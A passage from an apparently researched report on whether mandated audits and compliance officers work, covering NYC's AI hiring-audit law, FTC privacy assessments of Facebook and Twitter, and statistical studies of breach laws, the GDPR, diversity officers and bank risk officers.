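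Some of the missing audits probably exist. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, while auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation. Coglianese and Lazer had warned that companies may avoid looking for problems they would have to fix, but these clients did look and then withheld the results.

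*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits in 44 reports, collected by November 2024. The researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In this larger set, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, but many of the better results were unreliable because 83% of audits had applicants whose race or sex was unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, 28% could be.

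About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. The rules allow this when an employer has too little data, but some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit can't show how the tool treats real applicants, but the employer could still post it as the work of an independent auditor.

New York State's comptroller later checked how well the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. Enforcement relies on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department's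 reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The clearest change in conduct that Wright and colleagues found was at a company that responded to the law by no longer using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, which let it avoid the audit. It kept using the tools elsewhere, so applicants in other cities may still face the same software.

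### What an imperfect assessment is still good for

The law professor Andrew Selbst predicted much of this in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). An algorithmic impact assessment is a developer's written review of the harm an automated system could do, completed before the system is put into use. Selbst distinguished two purposes. The first is to make companies think about harm early enough to prevent it. He thought the profit motive and the fear of lawsuits would often defeat this purpose, because only the company knows the system well enough to assess it. The second is to leave a record from which regulators and researchers can learn, which he argued could work even if many companies complied halfheartedly.

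New York's experience partly supports him. Gerchick and colleagues learned a good deal from poor audits, including how to write a better law. But they spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address, which erased the old results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the regulator and keep old audits online.

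Governments have trouble keeping such records even for their own AI. A separate state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Biometric Update's *Govt falls short on data privacy amid growing tech dependence* describes a GAO review, which found that federal agencies often assess AI's effects on civil liberties case by case or put the work off, partly because they lack people who understand both the technology and the law. If an agency assesses a system only after putting it into use, the record may still be useful to researchers, but it doesn't help the people the system has already affected.

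## Facebook under two FTC orders

Companies mostly keep their impact assessments private, but an FTC order requires an outside assessor. Facebook has operated under such orders since 2012, and its case is the best documented. The second order set much stricter terms for the assessor, so we can compare what outside firms reported about the same company under each.

### Good reports during a scandal

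In its first case against Facebook, the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about how far they could control who saw their private information. Facebook settled in November 2011, and the order became final in summer 2012, though some writers date it to 2011. The order required a privacy program "reasonably designed" to address the risks of new and existing products, and an assessment every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor.

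FTC officials had high hopes for these assessments. David Vladeck, then the agency's head of consumer protection, said auditors would make sure that Google and Facebook were keeping the commitments in their privacy policies. His colleague James Kohm said the FTC didn't want an auditor who would just rubber-stamp a company's procedures. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, collected these statements and compared them with what the assessors delivered. (Megan Gray is a lawyer who had worked at the FTC.)

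In 2014 a researcher named Aleksandr Kogan gathered data through a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook also let apps collect data about a user's friends, so he obtained information on up to 87 million people. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 and told those involved to delete the data. The full story did not become public until March 2018.

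In April 2017 PwC reported that, over the two years up to 11 February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls had worked with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes the opinion, and EPIC obtained a redacted copy of the report. Facebook had known about the transfer of user data to Cambridge Analytica for more than half of those two years. According to 9to5Mac, it isn't clear whether Facebook told PwC about the transfer, or whether it had to.

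PwC may have been right that the controls in use in 2016 would have prevented a repeat, because Facebook had stopped most apps from collecting friends' data by mid-2015. But PwC also gave a favorable report on the previous two years, when the harvest took place. And a privacy program that was working well in 2016 should have made Facebook confirm that the data was gone and consider telling the people it came from.

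Some people inside Facebook had seen the danger much earlier. Gray cites an interview with a former employee, Sandy Parakilas, who said that in 2011 and 2012 he urged senior executives to use their contractual right to audit outside developers. If his account is right, the first three steps of oversight worked, since he heard of the problem, recognized it and reported it. The last step failed because the executives didn't act on his report. An assessor who checked only whether employees could raise concerns would have missed that failure.

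PwC may also have noticed more than its conclusions suggest. The IAPP (2018) describes a New York Times report that Facebook had failed to police how its partners handled user data. The problem had come up in an assessment under the order but was not pursued.

### A bar of Facebook's own design

Gray blames the good reports largely on the kind of review that Google and Facebook chose. In an attestation, management makes a claim, called an assertion, and the outside firm gives an opinion on it. At Facebook the process went roughly like this:

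1. Facebook stated what its privacy program was supposed to achieve. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) counted nine such assertions.
2. Facebook wrote policies and procedures, called controls, to support the assertions. It had 61 at the time.
3. PwC tested whether Facebook was carrying out the controls on this list.
4. PwC gave an opinion on whether the controls worked well enough, based on the program that Facebook had described.

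The process didn't require anyone to judge whether Facebook had chosen the right list of controls. Suppose one control requires every app developer to accept rules against selling user data. The assessor picks 50 developers, finds that all 50 accepted the rules, and concludes that the control works. A developer who accepts the rules and then sells the data passes this test. Facebook could catch that developer by checking what developers do with the data, but if the list has no such check, the assessor won't report that it's missing.

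Gray calls such assessments circular because the assessor certifies the program on the basis of management's own claim that it is reasonable. She quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar, writes down how high it is and jumps over it. Another expert she quotes says that an assessor checks whether a company has a strong password policy, while an auditor tries to set a weak password.

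The method suits privacy particularly badly because a company can't list a risk it has overlooked, and Gray points out that the FTC's privacy cases have usually come from something a company overlooked or didn't properly disclose. Facebook said it had used one of the detailed public standards for privacy programs as a benchmark, but Gray found no resemblance between that standard and the assertions PwC tested. The order required the assessor to explain why the controls suited a company of Facebook's size and kind, but PwC mostly repeated the order's wording and added that management had developed the criteria.

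Google's assessments, also by PwC, had the same weakness. They amounted to seven points, including that Google had a written program and employees working on it. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, asked how a 22-page report could cover everything Google did with data across all its products. The public version of the first report doesn't mention that Google had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, although the FTC brought a case over conduct in the same period.

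Hoofnagle published his critique in 2016, two years before Gray's. In his abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he observes that fines hardly matter to companies this rich, so regulators rely on monitoring instead. He argues that policymakers mistake an assessment for a formal audit, and that this mistake lets both the FTC and the company present the assessment as effective oversight.

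Neither critic could see most of PwC's work, because the public reports are heavily redacted and the assessors' contracts are secret. But the main flaw is plain from the wording of the opinion, and it would remain even if PwC tested the 61 controls thoroughly.

The FTC did read the reports. In June 2015 it asked how PwC had dealt with the companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", on the understanding that Facebook would pass it to the FTC. PwC had left out independently run affiliates, except where they used Facebook's products or controls. Facebook added a control for acquisitions that year, and the FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017. These questions may have improved Facebook's list of controls a little, but they were about which companies the program covered, and Cambridge Analytica had got its data from an app on Facebook itself.

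In accepting these reports, the FTC came close to the deference that Edelman described. It is a small agency, though according to Gray it could have demanded the material behind an assessment and expected an answer within ten days. Still, it never fully accepted a favorable report as a defense. In 2015 Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in dissent that the FTC shouldn't fault the data security of LifeLock, an identity-protection company, if an outside assessor had approved it. PwC's favorable reports didn't protect Facebook from a penalty either.

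Ireland's data protection authority did its own checking and achieved more with Facebook. After reviewing the company in 2011 and 2012, it required 45 specific changes, and Facebook told the FTC that the review had substantially boosted its privacy work. Coglianese and Lazer would expect such results from an outsider with access and expertise, although the review evidently didn't prevent Kogan from harvesting user data two years later.

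### What the 2020 order changed

The FTC was already reviewing its light-touch approach to privacy assessments in early 2019, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). That July it announced a new settlement with Facebook, which a federal court approved in April 2020. Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. A company can have a fully documented privacy program and still make exceptions for valuable partners. One of the FTC's allegations was that when developers broke Facebook's rules, the company often considered how much money it made from them before deciding what to do.

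The new order dealt with several of the weaknesses that Gray and Hoofnagle had described.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | $5 billion |
| Board of directors | No special role | An independent privacy committee |
| Chief executive | No certification | Must certify compliance every quarter |
| Officers in charge | Facebook appoints and removes them | Only the board's committee can remove them |
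| New products | The program must address their risks | Facebook must review each one before launch |
| Assessor's evidence | May rest on management's assertions | May not rest mainly on management's word |
| Assessor's report | An opinion on whether the controls work | Must also identify gaps and weaknesses |
| Assessor's power to stop a launch | None | None |

The compliance officers got more protection than a DPO has under the GDPR, because Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can't remove them for any reason without the committee's approval. He could also face civil and criminal penalties if his quarterly certification is false. That gives him a personal reason to find out about problems and his staff a reason to produce paperwork he can rely on.

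Gray had suggested that the FTC hire and direct the assessors itself and bill the company. Under the order, Facebook still proposed the assessor, but the board's committee, the FTC and the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it didn't change the company's structure or financial incentives, which he thought had led to the violations.

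### What the second assessor found

Facebook's new assessor was Protiviti, a consulting firm. Its first report ran to more than 230 pages but covered only six months, from late October 2020 to April 2021, when the program was new. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) describes the executive summary, which the news service MLex obtained through a public records request. Protiviti said it had not relied on management's assertions. It based its evaluation on principles from NIST, the US standards agency, so Facebook no longer set the standard it was judged by.

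Protiviti called the program's scope and structure "appropriately comprehensive" and found the main elements in place. But it also reported "gaps and weaknesses" that would take substantial further work and money to fix, and said Facebook had moved too slowly in several areas.

Outsiders can't tell how serious these gaps were, because Facebook and the FTC blacked out the details. A 2019 Supreme Court ruling requires the FTC to accept a company's view of what is confidential unless the agency can show that the company doesn't treat the information as confidential. MLex later received the rest of the report, and its article *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* notes that the redactions hid even a count of documents.

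Facebook did disclose three broad themes in its letter to the FTC and in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, a post by Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product. The central privacy team needed to become more effective as an independent compliance function, the company needed to think more about risks and controls and document them consistently, and it should build more of its safeguards into technology. The first theme is the most worrying. If the privacy team wasn't yet independent enough to oversee product teams, it would have had trouble holding back a profitable product. Protti reported to the chief technology officer.

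Some evidence suggests that the assessment had an effect. Facebook (2021) told the FTC that Protiviti's feedback had led to immediate improvements in several instances, but the public version of the letter gives no example. In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, shut down Facebook's face recognition system and deleted more than a billion people's face templates. The 2020 order had restricted its use of face recognition. But Meta had also just paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over the same technology, so its privacy reviewers may have had little to do with the decision.

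The contrast between the two assessors is good evidence that the terms of an assessment matter. PwC worked from management's assertions and approved the program, while Protiviti had to gather its own evidence and reported substantial gaps. The evidence is weaker because other things changed too. Protiviti was a different firm, assessing a program that Facebook had rebuilt from scratch and run for only six months, and it knew how the Cambridge Analytica scandal had damaged the reputation of PwC's reports. The order also told it to identify gaps, so even a fairly lenient assessor would have listed some. Experiments on who pays auditors isolate a single factor much better. Still, PwC had reported on Facebook for years under the old terms without reporting substantial gaps, so the choice of firm probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

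### The dispute over tougher terms

In May 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's report against Meta in an order to show cause, which starts a procedure that lets the company argue against a proposed change before the agency decides. The FTC wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* that the breadth and significance of the gaps posed substantial risks to the public. The agency also alleged that Meta had given app developers access to users' private data as recently as mid-2020, as Appel (2023) reported. It further alleged that some children using Messenger Kids, a chat app in which parents approve a child's contacts, had been able to talk to people their parents hadn't approved.

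The FTC wanted to ban Meta from profiting from minors' data and to tighten the limits on facial recognition, according to KSL's *Meta cannot delay FTC from reopening privacy probe, court says*. It also proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order and had no material gaps.

This restriction would have given an assessor real power over products for the first time. It would also have made a critical report very expensive for Meta, giving the company a strong reason to look for a lenient assessor and dispute each finding. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts similar behavior when a company has to pay for whatever its own planning uncovers. The restriction could have worked only if the FTC had also watched the assessor closely.

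Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy*, calling the FTC's action a political stunt. The company expected to have invested more than $5 billion in its privacy program by the end of 2023, and said that each month it reviewed an average of 1,200 products and features before launch. It said it had found, fixed and disclosed the coding errors itself, years earlier. According to Meta, the unapproved contacts in Messenger Kids were all friends of approved ones, and the apps had only kept access past a 90-day limit that Meta had added voluntarily.

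These figures show that Meta made a large effort. At 1,200 a month, it would review about 14,400 products and features a year. But Meta didn't say how many it changed or stopped, and the total would be the same if reviewers had approved everything.

Meta's best objection was about timing. The FTC relied on a report about the first six months of a 20-year order, and it acted just before the assessor was due to present its findings on the next two years. A new program will have gaps, so the 2021 report is weak evidence about the state of the program in 2023. EPIC's *Coalition Letter Re* answered that the order required a working program, and that trying to build one wasn't enough. The letter may be right about Meta's obligations in 2021. But if the FTC wanted to know whether the program still needed new restrictions, it had little reason to act before seeing the second report.

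In a court filing, Meta (2024) maintained that it had addressed all of Protiviti's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the program's design and growth. If so, the stricter assessment led to repairs as well as criticism, and that would be the best evidence in this case that a mandated program can work. But the public version of this part of the filing contains little more than headings.

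The courts have not settled who may change the order. A federal judge refused to stop the FTC in November 2023, but an appeals court reversed that decision in May 2025 and sent the case back, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). In April 2026, the US government was still defending the FTC's power to modify the order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta told the judge that only his court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The launch restriction is still a proposal three and a half years after the FTC announced it.

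In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied on 26 occasions, including about data privacy and its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The case was about what Meta told the public, so it doesn't show how well the privacy reviews worked, but it is a reason to seek evidence about them beyond Meta's own statements.

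### Software takes over the reviews

Meta changed how it reviews products while the order was still in dispute. In May 2025 NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for privacy. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a product before launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm before launch that it had met the requirements. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people on new and complex ones.

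In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk review organization. Protti, who was still in charge of privacy compliance, told staff the cuts were due to the shift from manual to automated reviews.

Automation could improve oversight, because software can apply the same rules to every product and engineers who get an answer at once have less reason to avoid asking. Protiviti had recommended more use of technology. But the software depends on what the product team enters, while a human reviewer who knows the product might ask about something the team left out. Sending only complex cases to people has the same weakness, because someone must first recognize that a case is complex. Meta hasn't published figures showing whether the new system catches more or fewer problems than the old one.

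### Twitter's narrower program

Twitter also broke an FTC order, but its assessors missed a different kind of problem. The company had settled with the FTC in 2011 after hackers took control of accounts, including Barack Obama's. It had to run an information security program, get an outside assessment every two years for ten years, and stop misleading users about security and privacy.

From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, but also used this information to target advertising. More than 140 million people provided it. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accepted a new order that also required a privacy program.

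An assessor of Twitter's security program would check whether hackers could steal the phone numbers. The advertising department had permission to use them, so Twitter could pass a security review that never examined that use. PwC at least assessed privacy at Facebook, even if Facebook wrote the criteria. Better evidence or a more independent assessor wouldn't have helped much at Twitter unless the assessment had also covered more than security.

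The 2022 order soon affected a decision at Twitter. Elon Musk bought the company that October, and its heads of privacy, security and compliance resigned within weeks. In December Musk told staff to give an outside writer full access to the company's systems, according to a 2024 letter to Congress from Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. Longtime security employees worried that this would violate the order, so they had colleagues retrieve material for the writer, and outsiders never got direct access to users' private data. The FTC has an interest in telling this story, but its account comes from employees' sworn testimony. All four steps of oversight worked here, against the owner's wishes and after the senior officers responsible for them had resigned.

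The company, now called X, petitioned the FTC in May 2026 to set aside or modify the 2022 order. In *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) argues that changing its name shouldn't release X from its duties. If the FTC grants the petition in full, employees who receive an instruction like Musk's will no longer be able to cite the order.

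## Statistical studies and experiments on compliance functions

Facebook's history can't show which changes mattered, because too many happened at once. Researchers who compare hundreds or thousands of organizations have a better chance of separating causes. They have rarely done this for privacy officers, though, and the most convincing results come from ordinary workplaces, banks and polluting factories.

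### What a study of privacy officers would need

Simply comparing companies that have a privacy officer with companies that don't would be misleading. A company may appoint one because it already takes privacy seriously, or because it has just had a scandal. Columbia Business School describes a similar problem with diversity targets. Companies that published targets did become more diverse, but the improvement had started before they published them.

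A researcher would need companies that have a data protection officer (DPO) for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. German law nearly provides this. Companies just above its 20-person threshold must have a DPO and those just below it usually needn't, but the two groups should otherwise be similar. If Germany drops the rule in 2028, a researcher could check whether companies just above the old threshold start to do worse than those just below it. Some companies may have stayed at 19 people to avoid the requirement, which would slightly bias the comparison, and the result would be weak evidence about a company the size of Google. The researcher would also need a measure of harm from a source other than the DPO.

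Nobody seems to have published such a study of either DPOs or CPOs. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found few empirical studies of impact assessments and none of several other parts of the regulation. Researchers had mostly studied privacy policies and consent notices, which anyone can collect from a website. Corren (2026), in *Privacy Law's Reality Check*, reviewed the research again and still thought researchers and regulators concentrated on procedure and visible behavior and neglected what companies do with data out of sight. The survey of DPOs that the CNIL analyzed has no comparison group, so it doesn't fill the gap.

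The nearest substitutes are studies of the laws surrounding the officer's role. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome among a group affected by a new law with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. The difference between the two changes is the law's estimated effect, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

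### Why breach counts mislead

These studies usually measure outcomes by the number of data breaches that companies reported or outsiders discovered. Suppose a company suffers ten breaches a year and notices four. It then hires a good security chief, and the next year it suffers eight and notices six. The recorded number has risen by half even though the real number has fallen by a fifth.

Haislip, Lim and Pinsker studied large American companies from 2005 to 2013 in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* and found that companies were more likely to detect and report breaches if they had a technology committee on the board or a chief executive with IT expertise. Their later article, *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, used data up to 2017 and linked chief executives with IT expertise to fewer breaches. Perhaps the experts first uncovered existing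 problems and then prevented new ones, or the difference between the findings may just depend on the years chosen.

*Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) gives some support to the first explanation. Companies with technology committees identified breaches faster than those without, which suggests that oversight helps companies recognize problems. But the researchers had not ruled out that better-run companies were more likely both to set up committees and to find breaches sooner.

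Breaches also lead companies to create oversight. According to the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*, companies that had suffered breaches were more likely to put IT oversight into the written duties of their audit committees. Frank's dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, shows how much this can affect results. It covers 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021 and 1,080 confirmed breaches. In a simple comparison, most forms of board oversight were associated with more breaches. When Frank compared each company with itself in other years (fixed effects), companies had fewer breaches while they had a cybersecurity committee. This method accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as size or line of business, but not for a change of management that brings in both a committee and better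 security.

European researchers have even less data because, as *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) notes, regulators there release only limited information about the breaches companies report to them.

Companies can also violate people's privacy deliberately, without a breach, as when a company uploads its users' address books or when Twitter used security phone numbers for advertising. Neither would appear in a count of breaches. We therefore learn more from these studies about security teams than about whether a privacy officer can change a product.

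### Conflicting results on breach-notification laws

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring organizations to tell people when their data had leaked. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed said such laws had helped them get attention and money from their boards. If so, breaches should have become rarer.

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) used a public database of breaches from 2005 to 2019 to compare states before and after each law took effect. They found that the laws reduced neither the number of breaches nor the number of records exposed, even where victims could sue. The estimated effects were close to zero and had little statistical uncertainty, which they call precisely estimated nulls.

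Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, studied the same kind of laws and found a significant fall in breaches. They followed individual companies, and the fall was largest among those that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives specializing in IT and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls. This is about the closest the research comes to linking a privacy law, a new overseer and less harm. It doesn't show that the new executives caused the fall, since the companies were also repairing their controls.

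The two studies may differ partly because they counted different things. A state's total includes many organizations with little sensitive data, which could hide an improvement among the companies that Kim and colleagues found most responsive. The laws also make companies disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, which would raise the recorded number and could hide a real fall in Vaaler and Greenwood's figures. The fall that Kim and colleagues found is more impressive because the extra disclosure should have raised their count.

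Vaaler and Greenwood point out that a notification law protects a state's residents wherever the company is based. When California passed the first one in 2003, an Ohio retailer with customers in California had to obey it, although Ohio had no such law yet. If much of the country was already complying, comparing states would understate the laws' effect.

Because states passed notification laws in different years, the usual method partly compares states just passing a law with states that already have one. If a law's effect grows over time, this can distort the estimate or even reverse its sign. Fitzgerald reran an unrelated study of businesses that had this weakness and found that 21% to 36% of the individual effects had received negative weights. With newer methods, none of the estimates he replicated differed significantly from zero. This is a good reason to rerun both studies of notification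 laws, though it doesn't refute either.

Vaaler and Greenwood's result on identity theft, unlike their others, doesn't depend on companies admitting to breaches, because it uses FTC figures. The scale of identity theft fell in the early years of the laws, from 2005 to 2010, but they found no significant change over the whole period to 2019. Together, the results most likely mean that the laws made some data-heavy companies more careful without making the public much safer in the long run.

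*Cybersecurity* (2025), by the French regulator CNIL, estimates that the GDPR prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft in the EU. CNIL took published estimates that breach notification reduces identity theft by 2.5% to 6.1% and applied them to the cost of such crimes. It didn't measure any fall in European identity theft. If the effect fades in Europe as it did in the United States, the figure is too high.

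Supporters of notification laws mostly expect them to work by making companies afraid of losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this at Home Depot, the home improvement chain from which hackers stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. Because all the stores belonged to the breached company, the researchers compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles, where customers could more easily leave, with 114 that did not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have dropped more at the stores near a Lowe's.

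The estimated effect of a data breach on sales was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was roughly 16% to 19% either way, so the study could have missed a fairly large loss. The count of customer visits is better evidence, since it makes a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. The data came from debit card payments through one bank and covered only 20 weeks. Still, the result fits with *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), which reports that consumers tend to do nothing after being told of a breach. A privacy officer who warns the board that customers will leave may be overstating the risk.

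### The GDPR, stolen data and company boards

*The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) compares countries covered by the GDPR with others, using a security firm's records of stolen data traded online between 2017 and 2023 rather than companies' own reports. After the regulation took effect, the number of stolen data sets from covered countries fell by about 60% relative to the rest.

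The amount of stolen data available didn't fall significantly, however, because the data sets that still reached the market were larger, by nearly 70% in the long run. Frailey thinks hackers turned to bigger targets because small ones became less worthwhile. British survey figures are consistent with this, as small organizations accounted for 95% of reported breaches in the 2017 survey but only 48% in 2022. The total may still have fallen by an amount that his data were too noisy to detect, since 40% as many data sets, each 1.7 times as large, would make roughly 68% of the original total.

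Frailey's measure misses data that thieves keep for themselves, but it is the best outcome measure in the privacy research because a company can't improve it by ignoring breaches. His result also suggests that conduct changed. He cites an estimate that European companies cut the data they stored by 26% compared with American ones. But the GDPR introduced fines, security duties and notification along with DPOs and impact assessments, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Companies may have stored less because storing data had become more expensive.

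The GDPR also seems to have affected oversight in the United States. Klein, Manini and Shi (2021), in *Across the Pond*, examined what more than 2,000 American companies told shareholders about their boards. The share of boards that discussed cyber risk rose from 10.7% in the year before the regulation's final negotiations to 23.1% in the year after its adoption. The share that gave the board or a board committee explicit responsibility for this risk rose from 8.9% to 17.3%. Health-care companies, which already had their own privacy law, changed less. Companies whose boards changed most between 2014 and 2016 were less likely to suffer an attack or a breach from 2017 to 2019.

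The last result is encouraging, but it may not have much to do with the GDPR. Companies with a lot of European business changed their boards no more than others did. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that the regulation's influence spread beyond Europe. A series of well-known hacks may instead have alarmed companies at about the same time, and Klein and colleagues accept that such events probably played a part.

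It isn't obvious how these boards would have prevented a breach. Harvard Business Review (2026) cites a study of 239 directors on the cybersecurity committees of 62 companies. One director had a formal education in the subject, five had taken training or earned certificates, and 16 had relevant practical experience. According to *Inexpert Supervision*, directors without expertise didn't regard their own oversight as symbolic or insufficient, while expert directors saw what their colleagues lacked. A board like this might still help by funding the security chief's work and listening to their concerns. It would be much less useful for recognizing a problem the security chief had missed or left out.

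### Symbolic compliance in hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, made one of the few attempts to measure symbolic compliance directly. They followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded breaches. Hospitals with more security technology had slightly more breaches, though the researchers had expected them to have fewer.

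The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. In one group, more security technology was associated with a risk that kept rising. In the other, the risk leveled off after about a year. Angst and colleagues called the first group symbolic adopters, hospitals that buy the technology without making it part of how they work. These hospitals tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, while teaching hospitals tended to fall in the other group.

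The explanation is plausible, but nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the technology. The researchers used a model to identify two patterns of breaches, then labeled them from theory. A small hospital with diligent staff but no money for a night shift in its IT department might be classed as a symbolic adopter. The finding that buying more security technology didn't by itself reduce breaches doesn't depend on these labels, and it is a reason not to judge any kind of oversight by its budget.

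### Naming someone responsible

Research on workplace diversity has an outcome measure that privacy research lacks. American employers above a certain size must report every year how many women and minorities they employ at each job level, whether or not they have a diversity officer. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined these reports for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had started its diversity programs. They compared each workplace with itself before and after a program began, and controlled for nationwide changes from year to year.

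The programs that made someone responsible did best. The figures below show how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after an employer adopted a measure.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
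| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

Some of these gains were small in absolute terms. A 27% rise in the odds for black women meant that their share of managers rose from about 1.4% to 1.8%. Training was more effective for white women where an employer had also made someone responsible for diversity. Outside pressure also helped, as the odds rose by about 8% for both white women and black men after a federal compliance review.

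This is evidence about the fourth step, a changed decision, because it measures who became a manager. It can't show whether the diversity staff noticed problems that others had missed or just had enough authority to insist. Comparing a workplace with itself over time also doesn't rule out that a new boss both hired a diversity manager and promoted more women. And the federal reports put nearly all managers in one category, so the gains may have been mostly in junior management.

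*The impact of chief diversity officers on diverse faculty hiring* (Bradley, Garven and colleagues, 2022), a later study of American universities from 2001 to 2019, found that appointing a chief diversity officer had almost no effect on such hiring within four years. University departments usually choose their own professors, which may explain why the effect was much smaller than in earlier research. A chief diversity officer with no say in faculty appointments resembles a DPO who can advise on a product but can't hold back its release.

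Field research published in *Science* in 2025 also challenges the poor result for training. According to Raconteur, it found that small changes to how a company delivers diversity training can lead to more diverse hiring. Both findings can be right, because Kalev and colleagues measured the training that employers typically bought. For privacy, the comparison suggests that an annual course for all staff will achieve less than a named person with authority, but a short reminder just before an engineer decides what data to collect might be worth testing.

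Visible results can mislead even when the numbers are public. Nanyang Technological University's *The Hidden Cost of Corporate Diversity Pledges* (2025) reports that after the Black Lives Matter protests, American companies appointed more Black directors, largely by giving fewer seats to other minorities, while the share of Black employees fell. Rating agencies rewarded the changes on the boards, a pattern consistent with Edelman's work.

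### Risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer, like an AI developer's safety chief, may have to object to something that is making money. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

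Their main outcome was tail risk, the danger of very large losses. They measured it by a bank's average stock return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher score one year had lower tail risk the next. Those with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

The score mainly measures whether risk officers could take a warning to people with authority and be heard, not whether they recognized dangerous loans. In that respect, it supports giving overseers rank and pay instead of just more staff. But cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which helps if a bank's caution is stable but not if it changes.

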